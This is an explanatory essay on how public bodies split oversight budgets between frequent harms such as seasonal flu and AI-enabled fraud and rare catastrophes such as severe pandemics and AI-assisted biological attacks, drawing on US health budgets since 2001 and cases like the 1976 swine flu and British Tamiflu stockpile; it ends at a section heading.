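# How to split oversight budgets between common present harms and rare catastrophes

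## What is being divided, and between which harms

Governments pay public bodies to find, prevent and respond to harm. Health agencies run vaccination campaigns and track outbreaks, police forces investigate fraud, and in the past few years several governments have set up institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities. A body's oversight budget is the money, staff and testing capacity it has for this work.

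Part of that budget goes to common present harms, which already happen often enough to be counted, and part goes to rare catastrophes, which are unlikely in any one year but would cause very large losses. Health ministries have divided money between the two for decades. Bodies that oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now have to do the same with much less information.

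### Two pairs of harms

Seasonal influenza is a good example of a common present harm because it kills people every year, though the number varies widely. In the United States, it killed between 6,300 and 52,000 people a year from 2010 to 2024, according to *Influenza*, a reference page from the vaccination group Immunize.org. In the bad winter of 2024–25, it made 51 million people ill, put 710,000 in hospital and killed 45,000, according to estimates in the *2024–2025 Influenza Season Summary* from the CDC, the main US public health agency.

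The matching catastrophe is a severe influenza pandemic. In *Pandemic risk* (2017), Fan, Jamison and Summers use the 1918 pandemic as their model. It killed at least 20 million people in a year, or 1.1% of the world's population, and they think the true toll was probably far higher. They cite an insurance-industry model that estimates the chance of another outbreak on that scale at 0.5% to 1% a year.

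The everyday harm from AI is fraud that uses cloned voices, faked video and chatbot-written scam messages. The FBI counted AI-assisted fraud separately for the first time in its 2025 figures, and found more than 22,000 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Those losses are a small share of the almost $21 billion that Americans reported losing to all cybercrime that year, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

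The AI catastrophe to compare with it is a biological attack in which the attacker uses an AI model to help make or spread a pathogen. There is no yearly count for this harm, so estimates rely on judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, a category that includes bioweapons, at more than 10% within five years, even if governments and companies take pragmatic steps to reduce the risk.

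### Expected loss

To put a steady harm and a rare one on the same scale, analysts multiply the probability of an event in a year by the loss it would cause. The result is the expected loss:

expected loss = probability in a year × loss if it happens

When an event could come in several sizes, they do the multiplication for each size and add up the results.

In an invented example, fraud costs a country £400 million every year. That loss is certain, so the expected annual loss is also £400 million. A biological attack would cost £40 billion and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, so its expected annual loss is 0.01 × £40 billion, or £400 million. Measured by expected annual loss, the two harms are the same size.

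They would not feel the same size to anyone in charge of the budget. If the risk stays constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one attack in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which gives:

| Period | Total cost of fraud | Chance of at least one attack | Expected loss from attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | £400m | 1% | £400m |
| 5 years | £2bn | 4.9% | £2bn |
| 10 years | £4bn | 9.6% | £4bn |
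| 100 years | £40bn | 63% | £40bn |

A minister who serves for five years will see £2 billion of fraud and has a 95% chance of seeing no attack. Even after a century, the chance that no attack has happened is more than one in three.

Real catastrophes also vary in size. Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme events account for most of the long-run total. Pandemic deaths look heavy-tailed: Fan and colleagues estimate that pandemic influenza kills an average of about 720,000 people a year worldwide, mostly in rare, severe pandemics. In their fitted curve, at very high death tolls, doubling the toll cuts the yearly chance of exceeding it only about 2.5-fold, so enormous pandemics still add a good deal to the average.

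Comparing deaths with money requires an exchange rate. The usual one is the value of a statistical life, the amount policymakers assign to preventing one expected death, which is about $10 million in the United States. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains how such a figure is calculated. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. At that rate, the $893 million of reported AI fraud is equivalent to about 89 deaths.

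The value assigned to a saved life is not settled. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central value as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The US environment agency has stopped counting the value of lives saved when it assesses air pollution rules, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). British officials mostly use years of healthy life instead, and the Treasury values each one at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, the minister Livermore told Parliament (*Cost Benefit Analysis*, 2025).

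For the largest risks, economists often ask about a whole society's willingness to pay, meaning the largest share of its consumption it would give up to remove a risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head.

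### What equal expected losses leave out

An expected loss measures the size of a problem, but not whether spending reduces it. The CDC estimates that vaccination prevented about 12,000 flu deaths in 2024–25, which is roughly a fifth of the deaths that would otherwise have happened. Nobody can produce a figure like that for an attack that has not occurred.

A common rule of thumb leaves out marginal return, the reduction in expected loss from the next unit of spending. Under the risk-management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, effort should be proportional to expected harm. For the invented country, that means an even split. But suppose £10 million of anti-fraud work prevents £20 million of fraud, while £10 million of laboratory work cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 0.9%. The laboratory work is then worth £40 million a year and should get the money first.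 If it only cuts the chance to 0.99%, it is worth £4 million, and the anti-fraud work should come first. The two expected harms are the same size in both cases, but the marginal return on the laboratory work is different.

The example depends on a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody knows the probability of a rare catastrophe that precisely. Even for pandemics, the best-studied case, estimates differ widely. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated the coming year 100,000 times and got an average of 2.5 million deaths from respiratory pandemics. Influenza accounts for nearly two-thirds of those deaths, about 1.6 million, which is more than double the figure from Fan and colleagues.

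REPPARE, a research group at the University of Leeds, thinks even the direction of the revision is wrong. Its *When models and reality clash* (2024), a review of an earlier version of the same estimates, objects that the model relies on death rates from before antibiotics and includes pandemics larger than any recorded in modern history. It notes that tuberculosis, the deadliest endemic infection, kills 1.3 million people a year.

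A rough calculation suggests that the objection has some merit. Madhav and colleagues give a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 a 2–3% chance each year, and put direct Covid deaths in 2020–21 at 11 to 12 million. Multiplying the two gives around 300,000 deaths a year, so much of the 2.5 million has to come from pandemics much worse than Covid, where there is almost no record to check the model against. The disagreement is therefore mostly about events nobody has observed. The estimate isn't necessarily too high, though. Madhav and colleagues point out that small samples tend to make a heavy tail look lighter than it is, and they regard their figure as a lower bound.

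The spread is even wider for AI. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and they say their percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. If experts answer that the chance is 10% over five years, or about 2% a year, the expected loss is about $2 billion a year for a $100 billion loss and about $200 billion a year for a million deaths valued at $10 million each.

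Common harms are easier to count than rare catastrophes, but published totals may understate them. The FBI thinks its AI fraud figure may be too low because many victims never realise that AI was involved. The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost at $6.3 billion, about seven times the reported losses, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). An error that large could also change a budget, but better surveys can reduce it within a year or two, unlike errors in estimates of rare catastrophes.

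Expected loss also adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. People aged 65 and over made up 71% of US flu deaths in 2024–25. Pandemic influenza falls mainly on poorer countries. Fan and colleagues estimate 720,000 expected deaths a year, only 28,000 of them in high-income countries. Converting deaths into money makes this imbalance harder to see. Their total of $500 billion a year includes roughly $420 billion for deaths, or under $600,000 per death, because the method puts a lower value on mortality risk where incomes are lower. A rich country that counts only its own losses will spend less on pandemic protection than it would if it counted losses worldwide, and using a worldwide dollar total would correct only part of that gap.

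The harms also differ in how easily a country can recover from them. A country that loses £400 million to fraud this year can compensate some victims, prosecute some offenders and try something different next year. A £40 billion loss arrives all at once and may also bring down the hospitals, supply chains and tax revenue needed for recovery. Madhav and colleagues concede that their model can't handle the most extreme cases, because a truly massive pandemic might provoke an unusually strong response or cause total societal collapse. Multiplying the larger loss by a small probability treats it as equivalent to the smaller one, even though a country could absorb the smaller loss a hundred times and the larger one only once, if at all.

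### Why a body cannot avoid choosing

Governments have to divide oversight between harms because money, skilled staff and political attention are all limited. Skilled staff are often a tighter limit than money. Few people can judge whether an AI model gives useful help to someone who wants to grow a pathogen, and a body that assigns them to investigate scam tools has nobody left to make that judgment. Political attention is limited because a minister can push only a few things through in a year. Economists call it crowding out when one purpose loses money, staff or attention because another received it. REPPARE makes this argument against spending on preparedness, which covers the plans, staff, laboratories, stockpiles and research that a government pays for before an emergency. It argues that money for the next pandemic inevitably pulls effort away from other health needs.

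Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting catastrophes*, show that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. Projects to avert catastrophes are large enough to change how much the society has left to spend, so it can't judge them one at a time.

Some spending serves both purposes. A laboratory that analyses winter flu samples may also be the first to notice a new strain. Staff, systems and laboratories that do both jobs are shared capacity. They reduce the trade-off but don't remove it, because somebody still has to decide how many specialists to hire solely for emergencies.

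Leaving the split out of the budget doesn't help either, because the staff's daily work then determines it. Suppose an AI oversight body receives £50 million and an instruction to reduce harm from AI. It gets fraud complaints every day, and victims, journalists and members of parliament press it to act on them, but nobody complains about an attack that hasn't happened. By the end of the year the staff may have spent £45 million on fraud, a 90/10 split that nobody proposed or defended. A body that recruits mainly from national security may instead drift towards spending on catastrophes. Writing the split down at least lets people challenge it.

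### Why public health is the main comparison

Public health offers the longest record of governments making this choice. In the century between the 1918 influenza and Covid-19, new flu strains caused at least four pandemics and coronaviruses spread worldwide twice, according to *Global health 2050*, a report from the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health. Seasonal flu also returned every winter. The same agency often handles both kinds of harm. The CDC, for example, counts ordinary flu deaths and prepares for pandemics and biological attacks, so its budgets show how one organisation divides money between the two under the same politicians and in the same years. Policing and financial regulation also deal with many everyday harms, but with nothing quite like a pandemic.

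The comparison is weaker for AI in several ways. Pandemic models draw on centuries of outbreaks, while AI has few past events of any size. When Madhav and colleagues project risk over 5, 10 or 25 years, they assume that it stays at its current level. That is questionable for viruses, since they think the risk is rising, and very hard to defend for AI, where a probability estimated for this year's models may be out of date before the money is spent. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, define frontier AI without a fixed threshold because the boundary keeps moving, and they judge that the conditions that could trigger an AI catastrophe are still not understood well enough.

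The pandemic simulations leave out deliberate release, because including it would mean modelling the abilities and strategies of terrorist groups. They therefore exclude AI-assisted biological attacks. Although a flu virus evolves, only an attacker can study the government's preparedness plan and look for gaps, so the chance of an attack depends partly on how the defender has spent the budget.

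## How the United States has divided money between everyday health and biological emergencies since 2001

A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Congress responded by giving the CDC $940 million for the fiscal year ending in September 2002 to help state and local health departments prepare for a larger attack. Hospitals received money through a separate Hospital Preparedness Program, whose funding reached $515 million the following year.

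Both programmes still exist but are much smaller. The state and local grants, now called Public Health Emergency Preparedness, received $735 million in fiscal 2026, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement*, a briefing from the advocacy group Trust for America's Health. The hospital programme received about $307 million, based on an American Hospital Association notice that a proposed $70 million for 2027 would be a cut of $237 million.

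| | Early 2000s | About 2017 | Fiscal 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State and local grants, dollars of the day | $940m (2002) | about $650m | $735m |
| State and local grants, 2026 prices | about $1.7bn | about $870m | $735m |
| Hospital programme, dollars of the day | $515m (2003) | about $260m | about $307m |
| Hospital programme, 2026 prices | about $920m | about $350m | about $307m |

The inflation-adjusted figures are approximate and use consumer prices, which rose by a little over 80% between 2002 and 2026. Since 2002, the state and local grants have fallen by 22% in cash terms and by about 57% after inflation. The hospital programme has fallen by about two-thirds after inflation. Both programmes have had small cash increases since 2017, but prices rose faster, so both buy less than they did then. Because the population has also grown, the state and local grants have fallen further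 per resident, from about $6 in 2002 to just over $2 now, in today's prices.

The measured size of the cut depends a little on the starting year. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* (Watson, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) found a 40% cut from the peak in fiscal 2006, when the state and local grants stood at roughly $1 billion. Measured from 2002, the cut by 2017 was 31%. After adjusting for inflation, the grants fell by more than half from either year to 2026. Watson and colleagues wanted Congress to restore the $1 billion, and Trust for America's Health is asking for the same sum for 2027. But $1 billion in 2006 was worth about $1.6 billion in today's money, so that sum would still leave the grants well below their 2006 level.

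Up to 2017, spending on developing and stockpiling medical countermeasures (the vaccines, drugs and tests a country would need in an emergency) held fairly steady, while grants for local staff and hospital planning fell.

### From anthrax to influenza

The United States has no official total for its biodefence spending in the decade after 2001, because nobody in the federal government was adding it up. In *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, Watson and Watson (2017) list ten departments and agencies that share the work. They point out that neither Congress nor the White House budget office tracks the programmes as a whole, and that the programmes are hard to identify in agency budgets.

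Their own estimate for fiscal 2017 is $12.9 billion, almost $800 million less than the year before. It covers "health security", which is a much wider category than biodefence:

| Purpose | Share of the $12.9bn | Rough amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General preparedness and prevention across many threats | over 50% | over $6.5bn |
| Radiological and nuclear threats | about 20% | $2.6bn |
| Bioterrorism | about 13% | $1.7bn |
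| Pandemic influenza and emerging diseases | 10% | $1.3bn |
| Chemical threats | about 3% | $0.4bn |

Only about $3 billion of this was specifically for biological threats. Depending on the number they wanted, someone could put "biodefence" spending at $12.9 billion, or at $1.7 billion by counting only bioterrorism. Any total for the years after 2001 also depends on how biodefence is defined, so it is of little use without that definition.

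Early spending focused on deliberate attacks, though its size is less clear. Mizgerd (2006) reports in *Lung Infection* that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, spent $324 million in 2004 on smallpox, a disease that no longer occurs in nature. Then a strain of bird flu, H5N1, began killing people in Asia, and governments worried that it would start spreading between humans. In 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic.

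That request was the largest single push on pandemic preparedness in those years. Three-quarters of it, more than $5.3 billion, was for making, buying and stockpiling vaccines and antiviral drugs. Another $0.8 billion was for research on new ones, $0.6 billion (under a tenth) was for preparedness planning, and $0.3 billion was to help other countries detect and contain outbreaks. Congress had not voted on the request when Mizgerd wrote, but it approved most of the money over the following months as one-off emergency funding.

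Bioterrorism remained a priority alongside influenza. More than a decade later, it still had a slightly larger share of the dedicated money than pandemic influenza and all emerging diseases combined, according to Watson and Watson's breakdown.

### The CDC's budget in fiscal 2026

The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The total covers what the briefing calls the core public health programme, which leaves out a few large schemes whose cost depends mainly on how many people use them.

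| CDC budget line | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Share of 2026 core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparedness and response | $938m | $913m | 9.9% |
| Chronic disease | $1,434m | $1,433m | 15.5% |
| HIV, viral hepatitis, sexually transmitted infections and tuberculosis | $1,391m | $1,384m | 15.0% |
| Immunisation and respiratory diseases | $919m | $913m | 9.9% |
| Emerging and zoonotic infectious diseases | $760m | $781m | 8.5% |
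| Surveillance and other scientific services | $754m | $767m | 8.3% |
| Injury prevention | $761m | $761m | 8.2% |
| Whole core programme | $9,248m | $9,227m | 100% |

The budget has about $1.57 for chronic disease for every dollar on the preparedness line. Roughly four-fifths of the preparedness money goes straight to state and local health departments through the grants described above. The preparedness line lost $25 million in 2026, a small change in a budget of this size but more than the whole core programme lost. Funding for the core programme has hardly changed since 2023.

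About a tenth of this budget goes to catastrophes, but that figure is almost useless for estimating what share of its overall public health effort the United States puts into them.

The split is hard to measure partly because some budget lines pay for both kinds of work. The scientific services line pays for disease surveillance across the whole agency. The emerging diseases line covers new pathogens, but also food poisoning and antibiotic-resistant infections, which make people ill every day. Another part of the budget includes a further $360 million for public health infrastructure and a $25 million emergency reserve. If all of these count as protection against catastrophes, the share rises from 10% to about 31%. That is an overestimate, since most of the samples a surveillance laboratory handles have nothing to do with a pandemic. But the true share could also be below 10%, because some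 of the $913 million pays for people who also do routine work.

Another problem is that the CDC buys little of the equipment a country would use in a biological emergency. That is mainly the job of another part of the health department, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which pays for countermeasures and the national stockpile. ASPR received $3.69 billion in fiscal 2026, according to OncoDaily's *$48.7 Billion for Research, $116.8 Billion for HHS*. Together with the CDC's preparedness line, that makes $4.6 billion, more than three times the chronic disease line.

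The everyday total needs the same correction, because it omits Vaccines for Children, a CDC programme that buys routine vaccines for eligible children at an estimated cost of $6.1 billion in 2026. The Congressional Research Service leaves it out of the core programme because its cost depends on demand. Including it puts everyday spending far ahead again. Because the ratio depends so heavily on which agencies and programmes are counted, it is more useful to follow one budget line over time than to compare two lines in one year.

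Emergency funding makes the annual budget even harder to interpret. In a crisis, Congress passes supplementary funding outside the regular budget, and the sums can be as large as the regular ones. In fiscal 2023 the CDC committed more than $12.5 billion in public health grants, of which over $5.8 billion, almost half, was emergency money for Covid-19. The table above does not include this money. Some of the pandemic funding also paid for general systems, such as better data reporting, that serve everyday public health.

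### Whether biodefence crowded out routine work

Biodefence money crowded out routine health work only if that work would have fared better without it. Showing that one budget is bigger than the other, or that one rose while the other fell, doesn't establish this.

In early 2005 more than 700 American microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of NIH. They argued that since 2001, grants for work on possible bioweapons such as anthrax and plague had multiplied, while grants for work on other bacteria had declined. In their view, this diverted money from diseases that mattered to public health to diseases that hardly anyone caught. NIH's leaders replied that they had not diverted any money, because Congress had added the biodefence money to the existing budget. They also said the research would help with ordinary infections.

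The two sides were partly answering different questions, because new money can still draw researchers away from old problems. A laboratory that has spent years on a common bacterium can apply for an anthrax grant instead, and if enough laboratories do that, awards for common bacteria fall even though nobody has cut their budget. The claim that the money was new is also more convincing for the years up to 2003, when NIH's budget grew quickly, than for the years after, when it levelled off. Once the budget stopped growing, a large programme within it competed with everything else, even if it had begun with new money.

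According to Mizgerd, NIH spent roughly $28 billion in 2004, including $1.63 billion on biodefence and $287 million on lung infections such as pneumonia and influenza. Lung infections accounted for more than 6% of the world's disease burden, measured in years of healthy life lost, in 2002, an ordinary year. In rich countries, their burden fell only from 151 to 137 healthy years lost per 100,000 people between 1990 and 2002, while the burden of HIV fell by more than half.

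These numbers are good evidence that lung infections were short of research money, but much weaker evidence that biodefence was the reason. NIH spent $2.85 billion on HIV, which was also a present harm, and that was ten times what it spent on lung infections. Mizgerd suspects that lung infections received less partly because campaigners have no single microbe to fight. He also warns that attributing research money to particular diseases is "horribly inexact", since basic research may help with many of them.

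Mizgerd also argues that the $7.1 billion influenza request was so large partly because the country had neglected lung infections for years. If he is right, some of the emergency money was for overdue everyday work, which is a reason not to treat the two kinds of spending as rivals. This is his opinion, though, and he does not estimate how much less the pandemic plan would have cost after a decade of better-funded research.

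Local health departments are a better test, because the same small staff often handles both preparedness and routine work. These departments lost more than 51,000 jobs after 2008, according to a survey by their national association that Watson and colleagues cite. Preparedness grants were falling during that period too, which suggests that preparedness wasn't taking resources from routine work. The recession after 2008 is a more likely cause, since it reduced the tax revenue of the cities, counties and states that pay for much of local public health. Watson and colleagues connect the job losses with falling federal support for preparedness, but the 51,000 covers jobs of every kind, and they don't show how many the grants had paid for.

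Cuts to everyday health services also damage emergency work. In many departments, the clinicians who treat tuberculosis and sexually transmitted infections also investigate outbreaks and run mass vaccination in an emergency. When the Zika virus reached Miami, staff who normally worked on reproductive health went door to door looking for cases. A department that closes a clinic to save money loses those people for emergencies too, although the loss doesn't appear in any preparedness budget.

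Preparedness grants have, in turn, helped with more common problems. Trust for America's Health describes how Washington state used its grants to build a system for moving medical supplies. In the 2023 wildfire season, the state used that system to send out air cleaners for people at risk from smoke, within 24 hours of each order. In Tennessee, health departments tested wells and provided vaccinations after Hurricane Helene. The group advocates for more grant money and chose these examples, so they can't show how often this happens, only that at least some of what the grants bought was used without a biological attack or a pandemic. Most of that use was for storms, fires and large public events, which are more frequent than pandemics but still quite different from a clinic's daily work.

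The case that preparedness money crowded out everyday health work is strongest in research, where scientists could move to the better-funded subject, and weak in local health departments, where both budgets shrank together. None of the evidence comes from comparing places that received preparedness money with similar places that did not, which would come closest to settling the question.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

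For most of this period, the argument was about how to divide a budget that changed slowly. The second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, tried to cut the whole budget sharply.

In March 2025 the health department announced that the CDC would lose about 2,400 jobs, and said that the agency should return to its core work on epidemics and outbreaks. It later reinstated some of the staff. By 13 May 2026 it had also terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service, which doesn't divide the total between everyday and emergency work. That equals more than 60% of a year's core funding, though the comparison is imperfect because grants often run for several years. The lasting loss may be smaller, because courts have since reversed many of the administration's sudden cuts and some cases are unresolved, according to the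 physician Jeremy Faust (Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*).

The terminations make it harder to infer priorities from a budget table. Congress can vote $9.2 billion for the CDC, but the money has no effect if the department cancels the grants it was meant to fund. Congress responded in the 2026 funding law by giving legal force to the detailed tables of funding for each CDC programme, which had previously been only guidance. The law also requires the department to maintain enough staff for its legal duties and to warn the appropriations committees at least three days before it ends a grant.

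For fiscal 2026, the administration asked to cut the CDC's budget by about 40%. The House proposed cutting $1.8 billion and the Senate $0.1 billion. The final law cut the core programme by $21 million.

The administration's request for 2027 looks similar. It would give the CDC a core programme of $5.485 billion, 41% below the 2026 level. Much of that fall comes from moving programmes, including those for HIV and chronic disease, to a proposed agency, the Administration for a Healthy America. The programmes that would stay at the CDC would lose $1.2 billion, or 18%. The administration also wants to shrink or end some of the programmes it would move, and the $1.2 billion doesn't include those cuts.

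Everyday programmes would bear a large part of the proposed cuts. The request would end almost all of the CDC's chronic disease work apart from cancer and Alzheimer's disease, along with programmes on falls among older people, drowning and youth violence. It would also abolish the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which Congress created in 2010 as a permanent fund and which supplied $1.4 billion of the CDC's core money in 2026. Abolishing it would affect the everyday budget lines much more than the emergency one, because the fund pays for about two-thirds of the immunisation and respiratory line, nearly a third of the chronic disease line, and none of the preparedness and response line. The chronic disease line looked stable in 2026 only because Congress added $208 million from the fund while cutting the line's ordinary funding by about the same amount.

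The House Appropriations Committee took a different route when it approved a health bill by 34 votes to 28 on 9 June 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Association for Clinical and Translational Science's *News from the Hill* (2026) reports that the vote followed party lines and that the bill would give the health department $12.16 billion more than the administration requested. The bill would cut the CDC's funding by $1 billion, to $8.1 billion.

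The two parties' summaries of the 2027 bill emphasise different changes to the CDC's budget. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*, begins its CDC section with a cut of more than $800 million to HIV prevention and research. NACCHO, the association of local health officials, puts that cut at $793 million. The bill would also end a $160 million grant that states use for general prevention. The committee's Republican majority's summary, *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), highlights a $184 million increase for CDC programmes on readiness and emerging threats.

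This is the clearest case since 2001 of a single bill cutting money for common present harms while adding money for protection against emergencies. But the increase for readiness equals less than a fifth of the cuts to HIV work and the state prevention grant, and the CDC's total funding would fall by $1 billion. Most of the money cut from everyday health would leave the agency altogether, so the bill is mainly a spending cut and only in small part a shift towards catastrophes.

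The House bill would also shift money within preparedness. It would add $105 million for medical countermeasures and $65 million for domestic production of medicines and supplies, but cut the Hospital Preparedness Program by 77%, to $70 million. ASPR's overall budget would fall by only $44 million. As in the years before 2017, funding for products would fare better than funding for people and plans. The bill has exceptions to this pattern, as it would also add $45 million for public health data systems and $10 million for local infrastructure, both of which are useful every day.

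Congress has not settled health funding for the current fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its version of the health bill on 16 November, more than six weeks into the year. The government is running on a temporary measure that the House passed on 1 September, according to CBS News' *Congress passes funding bill to avoid October shutdown, pushing fight past midterms* (2026). The measure expires on 11 December. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that neither chamber had finished its annual spending bills by the end of November, and that senators expected another extension into February or March. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the Senate's Republican leader took a first procedural step on 3 December towards a package that would include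 an extension.

An extension normally keeps agencies at their existing funding levels. If Congress passes one without special terms for health, the CDC will start 2027 with roughly the same division as in 2026, including about $913 million a year for preparedness and $1,433 million for chronic disease. Faust expects Congress to reject the administration's larger plan again. Last year's final figure was much closer to the Senate's proposal than to the House's, which suggests that Congress may also drop the cut to HIV prevention, but neither chamber has voted on it.

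## What spending on health catastrophes has bought

Most of the health disasters that governments have paid to prevent never happened, and those that did rarely matched what governments had planned for, so it is hard to tell what the money bought. The best evidence comes from a few well-documented cases, mostly American and British.

### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu virus that resembled the 1918 strain. Blood tests showed it had infected more than 200 of them. People under 50 had no antibodies to it, and many scientists thought a pandemic was due. President Gerald Ford backed a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress voted $137 million for it, a little under $800 million in 2026 prices.

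The pandemic never came, but the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). Officials halted it in December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* reports that the vaccine was linked to about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. That implies around 450 extra cases, and since the syndrome kills 3–10% of patients, the campaign may have caused between 14 and 45 deaths. The vaccine could have saved far more people than that in a severe pandemic, but without one it protected nobody from swine flu.

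One member of the government's vaccine advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it. The argument against waiting was that flu might spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. At 4.5 million people a week, the programme would have needed about 24 weeks to reach half the population. But the deadline that rushed the government applied only to manufacturing. Producers grow flu vaccine in fertilised eggs, and the roosters needed to fertilise them were about to be slaughtered. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided in the autumn whether to use it. By the time vaccination began, nearly eight months had passed with no sign of the virus spreading.

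Sencer ran the CDC at the time and lost his job over the campaign, and Millar ran the campaign, so both had reason to defend it. They argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, but they accept that the decision to start vaccinating because of one outbreak deserves serious debate. They also point to some lasting benefits. The campaign doubled vaccination among people at high risk, whose shots also covered the ordinary flu strain then circulating, and its new monitoring system quickly detected the nerve disorder.

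### Smallpox vaccination in 2003

In December 2002, three months before the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush announced that the government would offer smallpox vaccine to health workers in case someone released the virus deliberately. Officials aimed to vaccinate about 500,000 people in 30 days and then up to 10 million. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 had taken the vaccine.

The government had already signed a $428 million contract for smallpox vaccine in 2001, and it gave states another $100 million for the campaign in May 2003. The CDC expected each vaccination to cost $10 to $15. Associations of state and local health officials later found average costs of $265 and $204, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005). The 1976 campaign had a budget of about $3 per person vaccinated, or $10 in 2003 prices.

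Volunteers faced a known risk from the vaccine without knowing their risk from smallpox. Among 37,901 vaccinated civilians, about 21 (5.5 per 10,000) developed inflammation of the heart or its lining, according to *Concerns over cardiovascular manifestations associated with monkeypox immunization*. None of them died, but 43% of them went to hospital. Officials never explained why they considered smallpox an urgent threat, and a Senate committee later judged the evidence that Iraq had the virus to be weak.

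The target was also poorly supported. The government's vaccine advisers had first recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, they raised this to 500,000 by multiplying roughly 5,100 hospitals by 100 staff each, which their chair called a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation.

The campaign also took staff from other work. In March 2003, 79% of the local health agencies that answered a survey said that smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. Some delayed childhood vaccinations or cancelled family planning clinics, and one struggled to handle a tuberculosis outbreak. The association that ran the survey was asking for more federal money, and it collected the answers near the campaign's peak, so the figure may overstate the lasting damage. Still, the survey is better evidence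 of crowding out in local health departments than their budgets are, because the agencies could name the services they had cut.

Some of the preparation proved useful within months. When monkeypox, a relative of smallpox, reached the Midwest in May 2003, every affected state had vaccine and trained vaccinators, and doctors were more alert to unusual rashes. But the CDC didn't hear about the outbreak for 13 days. Health agencies also said the smallpox work had helped them respond to SARS, a new coronavirus disease that spread from China that year. The Institute of Medicine, however, found little evidence to measure the benefit.

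### Britain's stockpile of flu drugs

Britain bought antiviral drugs so that it could treat people in a flu pandemic until a vaccine was ready. It spent £424 million on Tamiflu and £136 million on a similar drug, Relenza, between 2006 and 2013, according to the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament. Patients used some of the Tamiflu in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which turned out to be mild. The health service then had to write off £74 million of Tamiflu because the records of how hospitals and clinics had stored it were poor.

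The bigger dispute was over whether the drugs worked. Cochrane, a research network that reviews medical evidence, spent years trying to get full trial reports from the manufacturers. In its 2014 review, Jefferson and colleagues combined 46 trials of the two drugs. They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and caused more nausea and vomiting, but found no reliable evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Tamiflu roughly halved the risk of flu symptoms in people who took it as a precaution.

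Supporters of the stockpile replied that the trials mostly involved fairly healthy people with seasonal flu, few of whom would have gone to hospital even without the drug. Muthuri and colleagues (2014) examined records of more than 29,000 patients in hospital with the 2009 virus, and found that treatment was associated with 19% lower odds of death. Tamiflu's manufacturer, Roche, helped pay for that study, and doctors had chosen whom to treat, so treated and untreated patients may have differed in other ways. Neither the trials nor the hospital records are enough to establish how many lives Tamiflu would save in a severe pandemic.

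The purchase could still have been sensible. Britain's planners used a worst case of 750,000 deaths. Suppose a pandemic that bad had a 5% chance of arriving during the life of the stockpile, and that Tamiflu would have prevented 1% of the deaths. On average the stockpile would save:

0.05 × 0.01 × 750,000 = 375 lives

That is about £1.1 million per life. The Treasury values a year of healthy life at £70,000, so the purchase is worthwhile if each person saved gains at least 16 healthy years. If Tamiflu prevents 5% of deaths, about three years is enough, but if it prevents none, buying it to save lives is not justified, however likely a pandemic is. Better trials could have narrowed that range for a small fraction of the cost before the government bought the drug.

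### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

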